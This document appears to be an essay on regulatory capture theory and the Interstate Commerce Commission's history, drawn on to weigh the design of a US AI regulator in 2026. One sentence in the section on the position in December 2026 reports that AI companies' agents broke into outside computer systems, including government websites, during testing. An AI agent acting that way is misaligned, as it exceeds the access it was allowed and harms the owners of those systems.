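# Lessons from Progressive Era Agencies for Designing a New AI Regulator

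## What regulatory capture means, and which agencies supply the evidence

The United States supervises medicines, meat, banks and broadcasting through specialised federal agencies, but it has no such agency for artificial intelligence (AI). Several proposals of 2026 would create one, and they raise an old question about whom an agency serves when Congress creates it to control a powerful industry. An AI agency might make AI systems safer for the public, favour the largest AI companies through friendly supervision and rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or do both. The agencies that Congress built between 1887 and 1914 offer a long record of how such bodies behave once the industries they regulate have adapted to them.

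A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for an industry. Several early federal regulators were independent commissions, which are agencies led by a group of members with fixed terms. Until 2026, the president could remove those members only for a stated cause. An incumbent is a large, established company in the market the regulator oversees. In AI, the incumbents include the leading frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

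### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This is stricter than common usage, in which "regulatory capture" often means little more than that a regulator seems soft on business. The definition covers the writing of laws as well as their enforcement, so an industry can capture a regulator before it starts work, by shaping the statute that creates it.

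The hardest term in the definition is "public interest". Some scholars would infer it from the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and others would calculate it using welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these approaches. They ask only that anyone alleging capture state what the public interest was in that case, in a form that others could show to be wrong. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that what Congress wrote into the statute is one workable yardstick. This works well enough for an agency with a clear mandate, but less well for AI, because Congress has yet to write the mandate and developers are already lobbying over its contents. A regulator could faithfully carry out a law shaped by that lobbying and still fall short of what the public needed.

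Intent is the other demanding requirement, and it separates capture from several things that resemble it, including honest error. If an AI agency tests a new model, misses a dangerous capability and allows the release, the developer gains and the public loses. That counts as capture only if the developer had worked to keep the tests weak.

Pressure from a president is different again, because it comes from the government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Politicians can also push a regulator towards industry for reasons of their own. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence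 and Prevention*, cite Christopher Carrigan's research on the Minerals Management Service, the offshore oil regulator that became a well-known example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Carrigan found that some of the pro-industry influence on the agency came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile.

Capture is harder to identify when a company works through the president. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. That sequence is consistent with capture, but to establish it, a critic would still have to show that the sales harmed the public interest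 and that the lobbying helped bring about the decision.

The most common mistake is to infer capture because a rule helps a firm, when almost any rule helps someone. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had paid for the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi read this as a sign that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the mills' silence is also consistent with other reasons that rules survive: inertia, the many points at which the American system can block a change, and public support.

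A radio case shows how wrong such an inference can be. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts, so the stations had no need to pressure the commission.

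This matters for AI because any serious safety rule is likely to suit some large developer. Testing costs money, and a company with billions in revenue can afford it more easily than a start-up can. Regulators will also depend on developers for technical knowledge. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty, who used a theoretical model to show that in very complex fields, a regulator sincerely trying to serve the public interest may still favour industry because industry holds the information. In some cases that may be the best available outcome, better than either a ban or no regulation.

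Companies seldom write down an intention to capture a regulator, and Carpenter and Moss concede that their strict definition may miss real cases. They accept that risk because they think false alarms are far more common at present. Their choice is debatable for a new AI agency, because a legislator drafting a bill in 2027 can't wait decades for the archives to open, as a scholar can, and has to guard against capture that nobody could yet prove.

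Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. Suppose an AI agency's inspections would prevent ten serious accidents a year, but lobbying weakens them until they prevent only six. If preventing those six accidents is worth more than the inspections cost, the agency is weakly captured. Carpenter and Moss suspect that most agencies suffer some weak capture and that strong capture is rare.

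Capture can weaken regulation as well as add to it. The older literature dealt mainly with incumbents that used a regulator to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss believe this kind has become more common than the other. Their examples include preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. A captured AI agency could shut out small developers, or it could give large ones a weak federal rule in place of stricter state ones.

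### The agencies and the quarrel over their origins

Five federal laws supply most of the early evidence:

- **1887, Interstate Commerce Act:** Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to oversee the railroads and their rates.
- **1902, Biologics Control Act:** Congress required makers of vaccines and similar products to hold a federal licence.
- **30 June 1906, Meat Inspection Act:** Congress required federal inspection in plants that sold meat across state lines.
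- **30 June 1906, Pure Food and Drug Act:** Congress banned adulterated and falsely labelled food and drugs from interstate trade.
- **1914, Federal Trade Commission Act:** Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against unfair methods of competition.

Historians usually date the Progressive Era, the period of reform that produced most of these laws, from the 1890s to about 1920. The Interstate Commerce Act came a little earlier, but the ICC belongs in the comparison because it became the model for later commissions and because Congress gave it much of its real power over rates between 1903 and 1910. Political scientists also based the idea of capture on the ICC in the 1950s.

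On one reading of the Progressive Era, reformers brought business under control. *Institutional Economics and the Progressive Movement* (Novak, 2020) traces the new regulation to economists and lawyers such as Richard Ely, John Commons and Walton Hamilton, who wanted what they called the "social control" of business. They thought that law created markets and could therefore reshape them. Anger was also behind the movement. Novak quotes the Progressive writer Walter Weyl, who in 1912 linked many of the great American fortunes to "a swaggering financial brigandage" and listed the wreckers of railroads first among the offenders.

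The rival interpretation is that business wrote the reforms. The historian Gabriel Kolko made the best-known case for it in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), arguing that leaders of large firms sought federal regulation because competition was reducing their profits and because they preferred one national authority to many state ones.

Writers who take this view often quote an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general. Charles Perkins, a railroad president, was considering a campaign to repeal the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney advised him "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". He explained that the courts had cut back the ICC's powers, so its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", yet it satisfied the public demand for some kind of supervision. He also expected the ICC to adopt the railroads' view as it aged.

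As Carpenter and Moss observe, Olney's letter proves less than its admirers suppose. Olney was predicting what the commission would do, and we can only tell from the commissioners' decisions whether he was right.

Both readings can be true. Reformers could win a law that incumbents later turned to their advantage, and incumbents could support a law that later constrained them. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on another of Novak's essays, describe independent commissions as a partial cure for the bribery of legislatures, and say that special interests then targeted the commissions too. This mixed account is the most plausible starting point, and it allows the answer to differ from one law to another, unlike a single verdict on the whole era.

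This dispute matters for AI because some of the companies that a regulator would oversee are asking for oversight. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI safety laws, creating a patchwork like the one the industrialists in Kolko's account wanted to escape.

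A reader persuaded by Kolko will take the executives' praise as a warning. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, already does. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports his charge that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. A reader persuaded by Novak will worry more that fear of capture gives Congress an excuse to do nothing, which would suit Zuckerberg. Corporate support for a regulator, or opposition to it, is thus poor evidence either way, and the powers that a bill would grant are a better guide.

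### The position in December 2026

The federal government still has no dedicated AI regulator. The Commerce Department runs a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it has no power to compel developers. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Otherwise the government relies on voluntary promises and on older agencies such as the FTC, which has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those incidents did much to change opinion about AI. During the summer and in September, AI companies disclosed that their agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems during testing, including government websites. Executives signed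 a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast and about eight in ten want the government to make keeping it under human control a high priority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards. In November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. One of the new senators, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, had campaigned for a federal agency to regulate frontier models (Marwick, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, 2026). Trump keeps the veto, however, and has promised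 to become "Mr. Veto" (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that threat to push any AI law towards light regulation.

### How far the comparison reaches

The early laws gave regulators very different powers, so their history can help in judging proposals for an AI agency. Some officials could decide what a company could charge. Others could inspect a plant and condemn its product, prosecute a seller after a sale, or refuse a licence before the first one. Companies stood to gain from influencing the officials who held each power, and the record shows what they tried and how often it worked. Moss and Carpenter make a similar case for comparing agencies in general. They argue that if some resisted industry better than others, their defences are worth finding and copying. A proposal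 for an AI agency combines several such powers, and a reader can check how each one worked when an earlier regulator held it.

These cases are not a basis for estimating the odds that an AI agency would be captured. Even if a historian judged three of these five laws captured, that would not justify putting the odds at 60%. The cases are few, and scholars did not choose them at random; the ICC attracted attention partly because people already suspected it. The industries also differ. A shipper in 1890 could see what a railroad charged, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell how dangerous its next model is. Companies' aims may also have changed, if Moss and Carpenter are right that firms now press more often for weaker rules than for barriers against competitors. Historians may also revise their verdicts on the old agencies, as the radio case shows.

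## How an industry can gain control of its regulator: theories and tests

In 1892, Richard Olney predicted that the ICC would come to share the railroads' view, but he offered little explanation of how that would happen. Social scientists have since proposed several explanations, which differ on when capture begins, who starts it and whether anyone has to behave dishonestly. These differences matter for an AI agency because a safeguard against one form of influence can fail to prevent another.

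### Political allies and the ageing agency

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave an early explanation in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), based on an agency's need for political support. Congress can cut its budget, a president can appoint weak leaders, and rival agencies can take over its work, so its officials need a group outside government that will defend them. A new agency has the reformers and customers who campaigned for it, but they tend to drift away once the law has passed, while the regulated companies deal with the agency every week. If officials turn to those companies for protection, they have to give something in return, and their decisions begin to favour the industry even if nobody takes a bribe.

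Huntington thought that the ICC had come to depend on the railroads for political support. If agencies in general depend on their supporters in this way, an agency's decisions should shift when its supporters change, and an agency with several strong, opposed constituencies should be harder to capture than one with a single reliable supporter.

Marver Bernstein put more weight on how agencies change as they age. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he described a life cycle with four stages: gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In his account, years of public complaint produce a compromise statute that is often vague. The young agency is aggressive but inexperienced, and it spends much of its energy in court defending its powers against better-funded opponents. By the time the agency matures, the public and Congress have lost interest, and its officials settle into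 routines that suit the industry. An old agency mainly protects existing arrangements until a scandal or emergency forces a change.

Bernstein would have trouble explaining an old agency that remains strict. Huntington would look for the patients, customers or rival firms whose support had allowed it to stay strict. His account is more useful for designing an AI agency, because Congress can influence who has a stake in the agency's survival but can do little about its aging.

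### Companies that want to be regulated

Huntington and Bernstein assumed that an agency began with a public purpose and later lost it. Kolko argued that the industry's influence began earlier, when the law was written. He thought the large corporate mergers around 1900 had failed to suppress competition, and he called the business-led regulation that followed "political capitalism". If he was right, leading companies would ask for a law before the public did, and the statute would resemble their proposals.

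When a company asks for regulation matters, because a company that already expects regulation has good reason to ask for the mildest version. AI executives praised Hassabis's plan when states were already passing safety laws, so their support fits both Kolko's account and the possibility that they were trying to limit the damage from rules they expected.

The economist George Stigler turned a claim about one period into a general theory. According to Chicago Booth, he thought in the early 1960s that regulation was mostly ineffective, but abandoned that view as studies of its effects accumulated. In *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), he held that an industry usually acquires regulation that is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

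Stigler's mechanism depends on gains being concentrated and losses being scattered. Suppose a rule raises the price of a service by $2 a year for each of 100 million households, and the $200 million goes to four companies. A household would spend more than $2 worth of time learning about the rule, while each company gains $50 million a year and can easily pay for lobbyists. Elections do little to correct this, because voters choose representatives only occasionally and cannot vote on each policy. Stigler pointed out that a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten organised campaigns to elect someone more obliging, while the voters who benefited may never notice.

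The economist Mancur Olson had supplied much of this reasoning in 1965. Hovenkamp (2017), in *Appraising the Progressive State*, traces Olson's argument to the economics of cartels, which hold together best when they have few members with similar interests. Taxi operators depend on fares for their living, but fares are a small part of most passengers' budgets, so the operators are the ones who turn up when a city decides how many taxis to allow. Engstrom (2013) treats this kind of capture as a structural problem in which some groups win repeatedly because they can organise more easily than others.

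Stigler expected industries to seek four things from government: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash subsidies are less attractive than they look because newcomers can enter the industry and claim a share. Entry control, a regulator's power to decide which firms may operate in a market, keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

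Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, and railroads had an interest in strict limits. Weight limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (trucks competed best over short distances), and where more of the highways had good surfaces. All three relationships were statistically significant. Rules in Texas and Louisiana were more direct evidence. Both states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

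The Texas and Louisiana rule is hard to explain as road protection, since a heavy truck damages a highway no matter which stations it visits. The statistical results are less decisive because better roads can carry heavier trucks, so a legislature that cared only about its highways would also have allowed heavier loads where surfaces were good.

Stigler's second test concerned occupational licences, which make it a crime to practise a trade without permission. He compared when states began to license various occupations, expecting earlier licensing where an occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities. Every statistically significant result was in the direction he expected, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he acknowledged that they were "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities was clearly associated with earlier licensing, but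 the size of the occupation was not. Veterinarians, who had an organised group of customers in livestock farmers, obtained licences later in states with more livestock, which fits his theory well.

Critics in ProMarket call Stigler's analysis crude and his two cases a narrow basis for a general theory of regulation. That seems fair, since he showed that his mechanism could operate, but his evidence could not establish how often it did.

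He also expected politics to limit what the largest firms could obtain. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8%. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they often do better under regulation than their market share suggests. An AI bill that exempts small developers could therefore reflect concern about fixed compliance costs (costs of obeying a rule that don't grow with firm size), or the small developers' own lobbying.

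### Why an industry seldom gets everything

Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman asked in 1976 how far a regulator would go in an industry's favour. Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, compares the legislature in Stigler's theory to a grocery store, where an industry buys the regulation it wants, and the legislature in Peltzman's theory to an auction house, where competing groups bid for regulation.

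In Peltzman's model, a regulator sets a price, p, and the industry earns a profit, π. The regulator tries to maximize its political support, M(p, π), which depends on both. M_p, the change in support when the price rises slightly and profit stays the same, is negative because customers object to higher prices. M_π, the change in support when profit rises slightly and the price stays the same, is positive because companies reward regulators who help them.

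The regulator cannot choose price and profit separately, because profit depends on price:

π = f(p)

Profit rises as the price increases from the competitive level to the monopoly price. Above that price, so many customers leave that profit falls. The slope of the profit curve, f′(p), is therefore positive below the monopoly price and zero at it.

Putting f(p) in place of π makes support depend on price alone, as M(p, f(p)). A small rise in price then changes support by:

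M_p + M_π f′(p)

M_p is the support lost among customers, and M_π f′(p) is the support gained from the industry. At the price that maximises support, the loss and the gain cancel out, so the sum is zero. Rearranging gives:

f′(p) = −M_p / M_π

Because M_p is negative and M_π is positive, the right-hand side is positive. The slope of the profit curve must therefore be positive too, which puts the regulated price below the monopoly price. The profit curve is flat at the monopoly price, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing but pleases customers, and a regulator who wants support will always make that cut.

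Suppose each unit costs $20 to produce and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. The industry's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), and its slope is 120 − 2p. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Now suppose that raising the price by $1 loses the regulator as much support as $40 of extra industry profit would gain. To maximise its support, the regulator sets 120 − 2p equal to 40 and chooses a price of $40, at which the industry earns $1,200. If customers organise and the extra profit needed to offset a $1 price increase rises from $40 to $60, the price falls to $30 and profit to $700.

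In this model, an industry captures its regulator only partially, and how much depends on how well each side is organised. An agency that sometimes rules against an industry may still benefit it overall. In the example, the companies could truthfully complain that the regulator had cost them $400, even though competition would have left them with no profit.

Peltzman wrote about prices, but the same reasoning can apply to an AI safety standard if p stands for the amount of risk the agency permits. Permitting more risk saves developers money up to a point and worries the public. The analogy is weakest for M_p, the change in political support as p rises. Customers notice a higher price, but the public may not notice a higher risk until an accident, so a lax regulator could lose very little support for years.

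### Hidden facts, too many facts and a shared outlook

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole based a theory of capture on the fact that a regulator knows things Congress does not. In their paper *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991), Congress has to pay a monopoly enough to stay in business but does not know whether its costs are high or low. If Congress wrongly believes that costs are high, it pays too much and the firm keeps the difference. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that costs are low. It cannot invent evidence, but it can hide the proof and report that it found nothing. The firm therefore has a reason to reward the agency for hiding it, perhaps with a future job or with freedom from public criticism.

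Congress can respond by paying the agency to report what it finds. Suppose the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, but officials value the firm's favours at only half what they cost the firm, because favours are less useful than cash. The firm can then offer favours worth at most $5 million to the officials, and Congress has to match that amount. Congress can also make silence less valuable by tying the firm's payments more closely to its actual costs. A low-cost firm then gains less from being mistaken for a high-cost one, but it also has less reason to cut its costs.

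The danger of capture thus harms the public even if the firm never bribes the agency to stay silent. Laffont and Tirole suggest that the influence we can observe is only a small part of the effect, and that the larger part consists of rules that exist to prevent it. They also find that a group's power depends on what it wants. Groups that benefit when Congress is uninformed have a reason to bribe the agency to withhold information. In one version of the model, these include environmentalists who want less production as well as the polluting firm itself. Consumers who would benefit from the truth have no reason to bribe the agency.

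The model assumes that Congress itself serves the public, which the two economists admit oversimplifies. Even so, the model describes a central problem for AI regulation. The hidden fact would be a dangerous capability or a failed safety test, and the developer would gain if the officials who discovered it kept quiet.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the opposite problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones, or a court may overturn the rule. The law does little to limit how much anyone can submit. A company can send thousands of pages of technical analysis, followed by objections to every detail, and officials must spend their time on all of it. Public-interest groups lack the resources to read everything and eventually drop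 out, which leaves the agency negotiating mainly with the industry. If Wagner is right, participation should be lopsided, with the most complex rules attracting the fewest participants from outside the industry.

The two problems can call for opposite remedies. Requiring an AI developer to disclose more would help an agency if the developer was withholding information, but the same requirement could overwhelm the agency's staff if the developer responded with a million pages of test logs.

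James Kwak, another legal scholar, studied regulators who sincerely come to agree with the industry, which he called cultural capture. In his account, officials are more likely to accept an argument from people they see as similar to themselves (group identity), people whose success or intelligence they admire (status), and people they will meet again (relationships). His main example was financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. In Moss and Carpenter's summary, regulators absorb the industry's worldview so thoroughly that they believe advancing its agenda is the best way to serve the public.

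Cultural capture is the hardest kind to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. An AI official might oppose a release delay on the grounds that rival countries would overtake American developers. The official may have absorbed that view from former colleagues at those companies, and may also be right. Carpenter and Moss's definition depends on the industry's intent, so even a sincere official would count as captured if developers had deliberately cultivated that view to weaken regulation, but not if the official simply had the same training and friends as they did.

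### What an accusation of capture has to prove

These theories describe ways in which capture could happen. To show that it did happen, Carpenter and Moss would require three things:

- a stated public interest, open to disproof;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with that aim, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

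They compare much of the existing evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father. The quarrel would give police a reason to question the son, but a court shouldn't convict him because of it. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over new airlines comes closest among American cases to meeting all three requirements, but even there they question the proof of industry action.

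This standard rules out Stigler's own method of deducing a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed.

Proving that capture exists does not settle whether a regulation is worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter use algebra to distinguish weak capture from strong. B is the benefits of a regulation, K is its ordinary costs, and C is the loss that capture causes. If the government keeps any rule with a positive net value, capture is weak when B − K − C is above zero and strong when it is below. If a programme has benefits of 100, ordinary costs of 30 and a capture loss of 50, the public is still 20 better off, so capture is weak. If another has benefits of 40 and ordinary costs of 30, a capture loss of only 15 leaves the public 5 worse off, so capture is strong. How much influence an industry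 has is therefore a poor guide to whether Congress should abolish the agency.

Strong capture also needs a different remedy when it is corrosive, because abolishing an agency that the industry has already weakened would complete the deregulation the industry wanted. Governments can instead replace the agency, as the United States did with its offshore oil regulator after the Deepwater Horizon spill and France did with its medicines regulator after the scandal over the drug Mediator.

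### The quarrel over the free market as a baseline

A claim that capture has pulled policy away from the public interest requires some idea of what policy would otherwise have been. Olson used the unregulated market as that baseline, as did James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who developed a related theory in 1962. Hovenkamp thinks this is the main weakness of the capture critique. Scholars who believe that markets usually work will see a special interest behind almost any rule, while those who believe that markets often fail will see many of the same rules as corrections of market failures. Kolko is an exception because he criticised regulation from the left and did not favour the free market.

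Hovenkamp accepts that capture happens. He cites as a thorough example the federal ban on a whipping cream substitute, which the dairy industry obtained and the Supreme Court upheld in *Carolene Products*. Like Carpenter and Moss, though, he refuses to infer capture from who gains. Makers of archery equipment, for example, might profit from stricter gun control whether or not it benefits the public.

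Hovenkamp adds that an industry can capture a government to keep it from acting. The Constitution makes blocking a law easier than passing one. A bill needs both chambers and the president's signature, but a group can stop it with the support of the president and 34 of the 100 senators, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Hovenkamp gives tobacco, firearms and fossil fuels as examples of industries that organised effectively to delay or prevent regulation. The absence of a federal AI regulator may likewise reflect industry influence, since a developer can affect public policy as much by defeating a useful bill as by writing a harmful one.

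The historian William Novak reaches a similar conclusion from the Progressives' own writings. They saw regulation as a response to private companies' power over workers, customers and legislatures, and that power does not disappear when the government steps back. Drawing on his work, Moss and Carpenter compare special-interest influence, which economists rediscovered in the 1970s, to a chronic disease that American democracy has always had to manage.

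Later events also weakened Stigler's case. Within a decade of his article, the federal government was dismantling much of its control over prices and entry, even though incumbents benefited from it. It was also expanding rules on health, safety and pollution that many companies disliked. Peltzman later concluded that capture theory fitted trucking and occupational licences better than this newer regulation, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

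Mahoney offers the strongest reply from Stigler's side. He argues that the reforms ended government enforcement of cartels but left regulation in place. Agencies and their rulebooks kept growing, and rules on company conduct can also protect incumbents by imposing fixed costs that small rivals struggle to pay. He attributes the change partly to Congress. Until the 1970s, powerful committee chairs, chosen by seniority, could keep long-term bargains with an industry. Congressional reforms then weakened the chairs and multiplied subcommittees, which made those bargains harder to maintain. Industry jobs after government service became a more important form of payment as a result.

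Mahoney also argues that a company can tie its managers' pay to the share price, but an agency has no comparable way to reward officials for serving the public. Defenders of regulation therefore have to explain why they trust officials to do so. The theory also doesn't have to treat free markets as ideal. Stigler asked who could use the state for their own purposes, and a group with concentrated interests can use it to block a rule as well as to obtain one. On this reading, Hovenkamp's examples of inaction support Stigler's mechanism.

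But this reply makes the theory impossible to disprove if critics treat strict rules as evidence that incumbents wanted barriers to entry and weak rules as evidence that they wanted freedom. Critics can avoid this problem by stating beforehand which outcome the incumbents want and what the agency would do if it served the public.

### Evidence within a single agency

An agency's decisions are most informative about capture when the industry's interest clearly conflicts with the agency's legal purpose, because an honest agency and a captured one will do the same thing when the two coincide. A researcher who has found such conflicts can then look for the following kinds of evidence.

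| Evidence | Points towards capture | Points towards public service |
|---|---|---|
| Staff advice | Leaders overrule staff after private contact with a company and give no technical reason | Leaders change course because of new data that outsiders can check |
| Record of disputes | Incumbents rarely lose when a lot of money is at stake | Incumbents lose some of their most expensive disputes |
| Other supporters | Only the companies that gain wanted the decision | Users and independent experts also wanted it |
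| Handling of bad news | Officials delay or bury damaging test results | Officials publish them or report them to Congress |
| Failure to act | The agency shelves work on known hazards after lobbying | The agency explains the delay and deals with worse hazards first |

No single row of the table is enough to show that an industry controls its regulator. Incumbents might lose few disputes because they bring only strong ones, and leaders might overrule staff because voters elected a president who wanted lighter regulation. Elections do affect enforcement. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on mine safety, which found that political appointees measurably affected regulators' actions, beyond the industry's influence. Comparing decisions before and after a change of president can help separate the effect of elections from that of the industry.

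Kwak's form of capture needs a different kind of test, because sincere agreement with an industry leaves few traces in an agency's files. The agency, or a scholar with access to its records, could give the same evidence to qualified people with no ties to the industry and see whether they reach the same decision. If the agency's decisions consistently favoured the industry more than theirs did, that would be grounds for suspicion, though it would not establish who had caused the difference.

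Suppose an AI agency stops requiring outside testing before a model's release, which saves three large developers several months. A critic who blamed industry control would need to show that the tests had been catching serious problems, that the developers had pressed for the change, and that their pressure helped cause it. If the agency's safety staff had recommended dropping the tests before any developer asked, the accusation would be weak, however much the developers gained.

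## Power over prices and entry: the Interstate Commerce Commission

Before 1887, no federal agency had power over what private companies charged their customers. The ICC began with little influence over railroad rates. Over the next five decades, Congress let it set maximum prices, then set minimum prices, and finally decide who could run a trucking company. Scholars who think regulators serve incumbents use the ICC as their main example, and so do some of their critics, partly because the two sides have studied different decades.

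### Price wars on some routes, monopoly on others

A railroad has to spend heavily on track before it carries anything, but an extra carload then costs little to move. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* (1977) illustrates the problem through the example of two small cities joined by twenty competing tracks. None of the lines would attract enough freight to make a profit, and most would soon go bankrupt.

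Real routes had fewer lines but a similar problem. A railroad with half-empty trains gains from any rate above the cost of the extra trip, so it cuts its price to win freight, and its rivals do the same. Competition was especially fierce between Chicago and New York. Towards the end of the century, shippers on that route could choose among four railroads, or send grain by water when the Great Lakes were free of ice (Federico and Sharp 2012, *The Cost of Railroad Regulation*).

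Railroads tried to stop these price wars by pooling, or agreeing to share traffic or revenue so that no railroad gained from cutting prices. Glock explains in *Productive Railroad Cooperation* that pools kept rates high and prevented discounts. Many of them broke down, however, because a member could fill its trains by secretly undercutting the others, and courts would not enforce the agreement. In an 1876 letter, Albert Fink, who managed a large southern pool, doubted that voluntary cooperation would last and suggested that "governmental supervision and authority" might be needed. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history hostile to regulation, treats this letter as the start of the railroads' campaign for a federal cartel.

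Farmers and merchants in a town with only one railroad had no alternative, so the railroad could charge them more for a short trip than it charged a Chicago grain dealer for a much longer trip on the same line. Several midwestern states passed laws against such practices in the 1870s. But in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that Illinois could not regulate rates on traffic that crossed state lines, which left the regulation of those rates to Congress.

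The Interstate Commerce Act, which the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* reproduces in full, addressed the complaints one by one.

| Complaint | Rule in the 1887 Act | Limits of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| High rates | Charges had to be "reasonable and just" | The Act did not define the phrase or expressly let the commission set a rate |
| Secret discounts for large shippers | Railroads had to charge the same for the same service | The rule covered only traffic moving in "substantially similar circumstances" |
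| Dearer short hauls | A railroad could not charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it | The same condition applied, and the commission could allow exceptions |
| Pools | Competing railroads could not share freight or earnings | Railroads could still agree on common rates |
| Unpredictable rates | Railroads had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice of increases | They could cut rates without notice |

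The ban on pooling encouraged competition among railroads, but public price lists made collusion easier by helping them check whether a rival was keeping to an agreed rate.

The commission had five members with staggered six-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nobody who worked for a railroad or owned railroad shares or bonds could serve, and commissioners could have no other occupation. They could still take a railroad job after leaving office. The commission could demand documents and testimony, but it had to ask a court to enforce any order a railroad ignored.

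### Who wanted the Act

Landry and Stone's *The Trans-Missouri Case* lists farmers, merchants, manufacturers and some railroads tired of price wars among the Act's supporters. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko gave the most weight to the railroads. He argued that many railroad leaders welcomed or actively sought federal regulation to limit competition because their pools had failed. He relied heavily on the managers' own statements.

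Federico and Sharp find this unconvincing. Managers had reasons to slant their testimony at official inquiries, and it is hard to say which provision of the 1887 Act would have stopped a price war. The Act also banned pooling, which railroads had relied on to keep prices up and would probably have protected if they had written the law.

Votes in Congress are a more systematic test. The House and Senate had passed competing bills. The House bill, sponsored by the Texas Democrat John Reagan, set strict rules for courts to enforce. The Senate bill, sponsored by Shelby Cullom, was easier on the railroads and created a commission. The final Act combined Cullom's commission with Reagan's ban on pooling.

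Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), examined two House votes, one between the rival bills in July 1886 and one on final passage in January 1887. They compared each member's vote with economic features of the district, such as the amount of railroad capital, the return on it and the value of farmland. They concluded that railroads and short-haul shippers each had enough influence in Congress to win something, so the Act was neither purely a cartel device nor purely a protection for the public.

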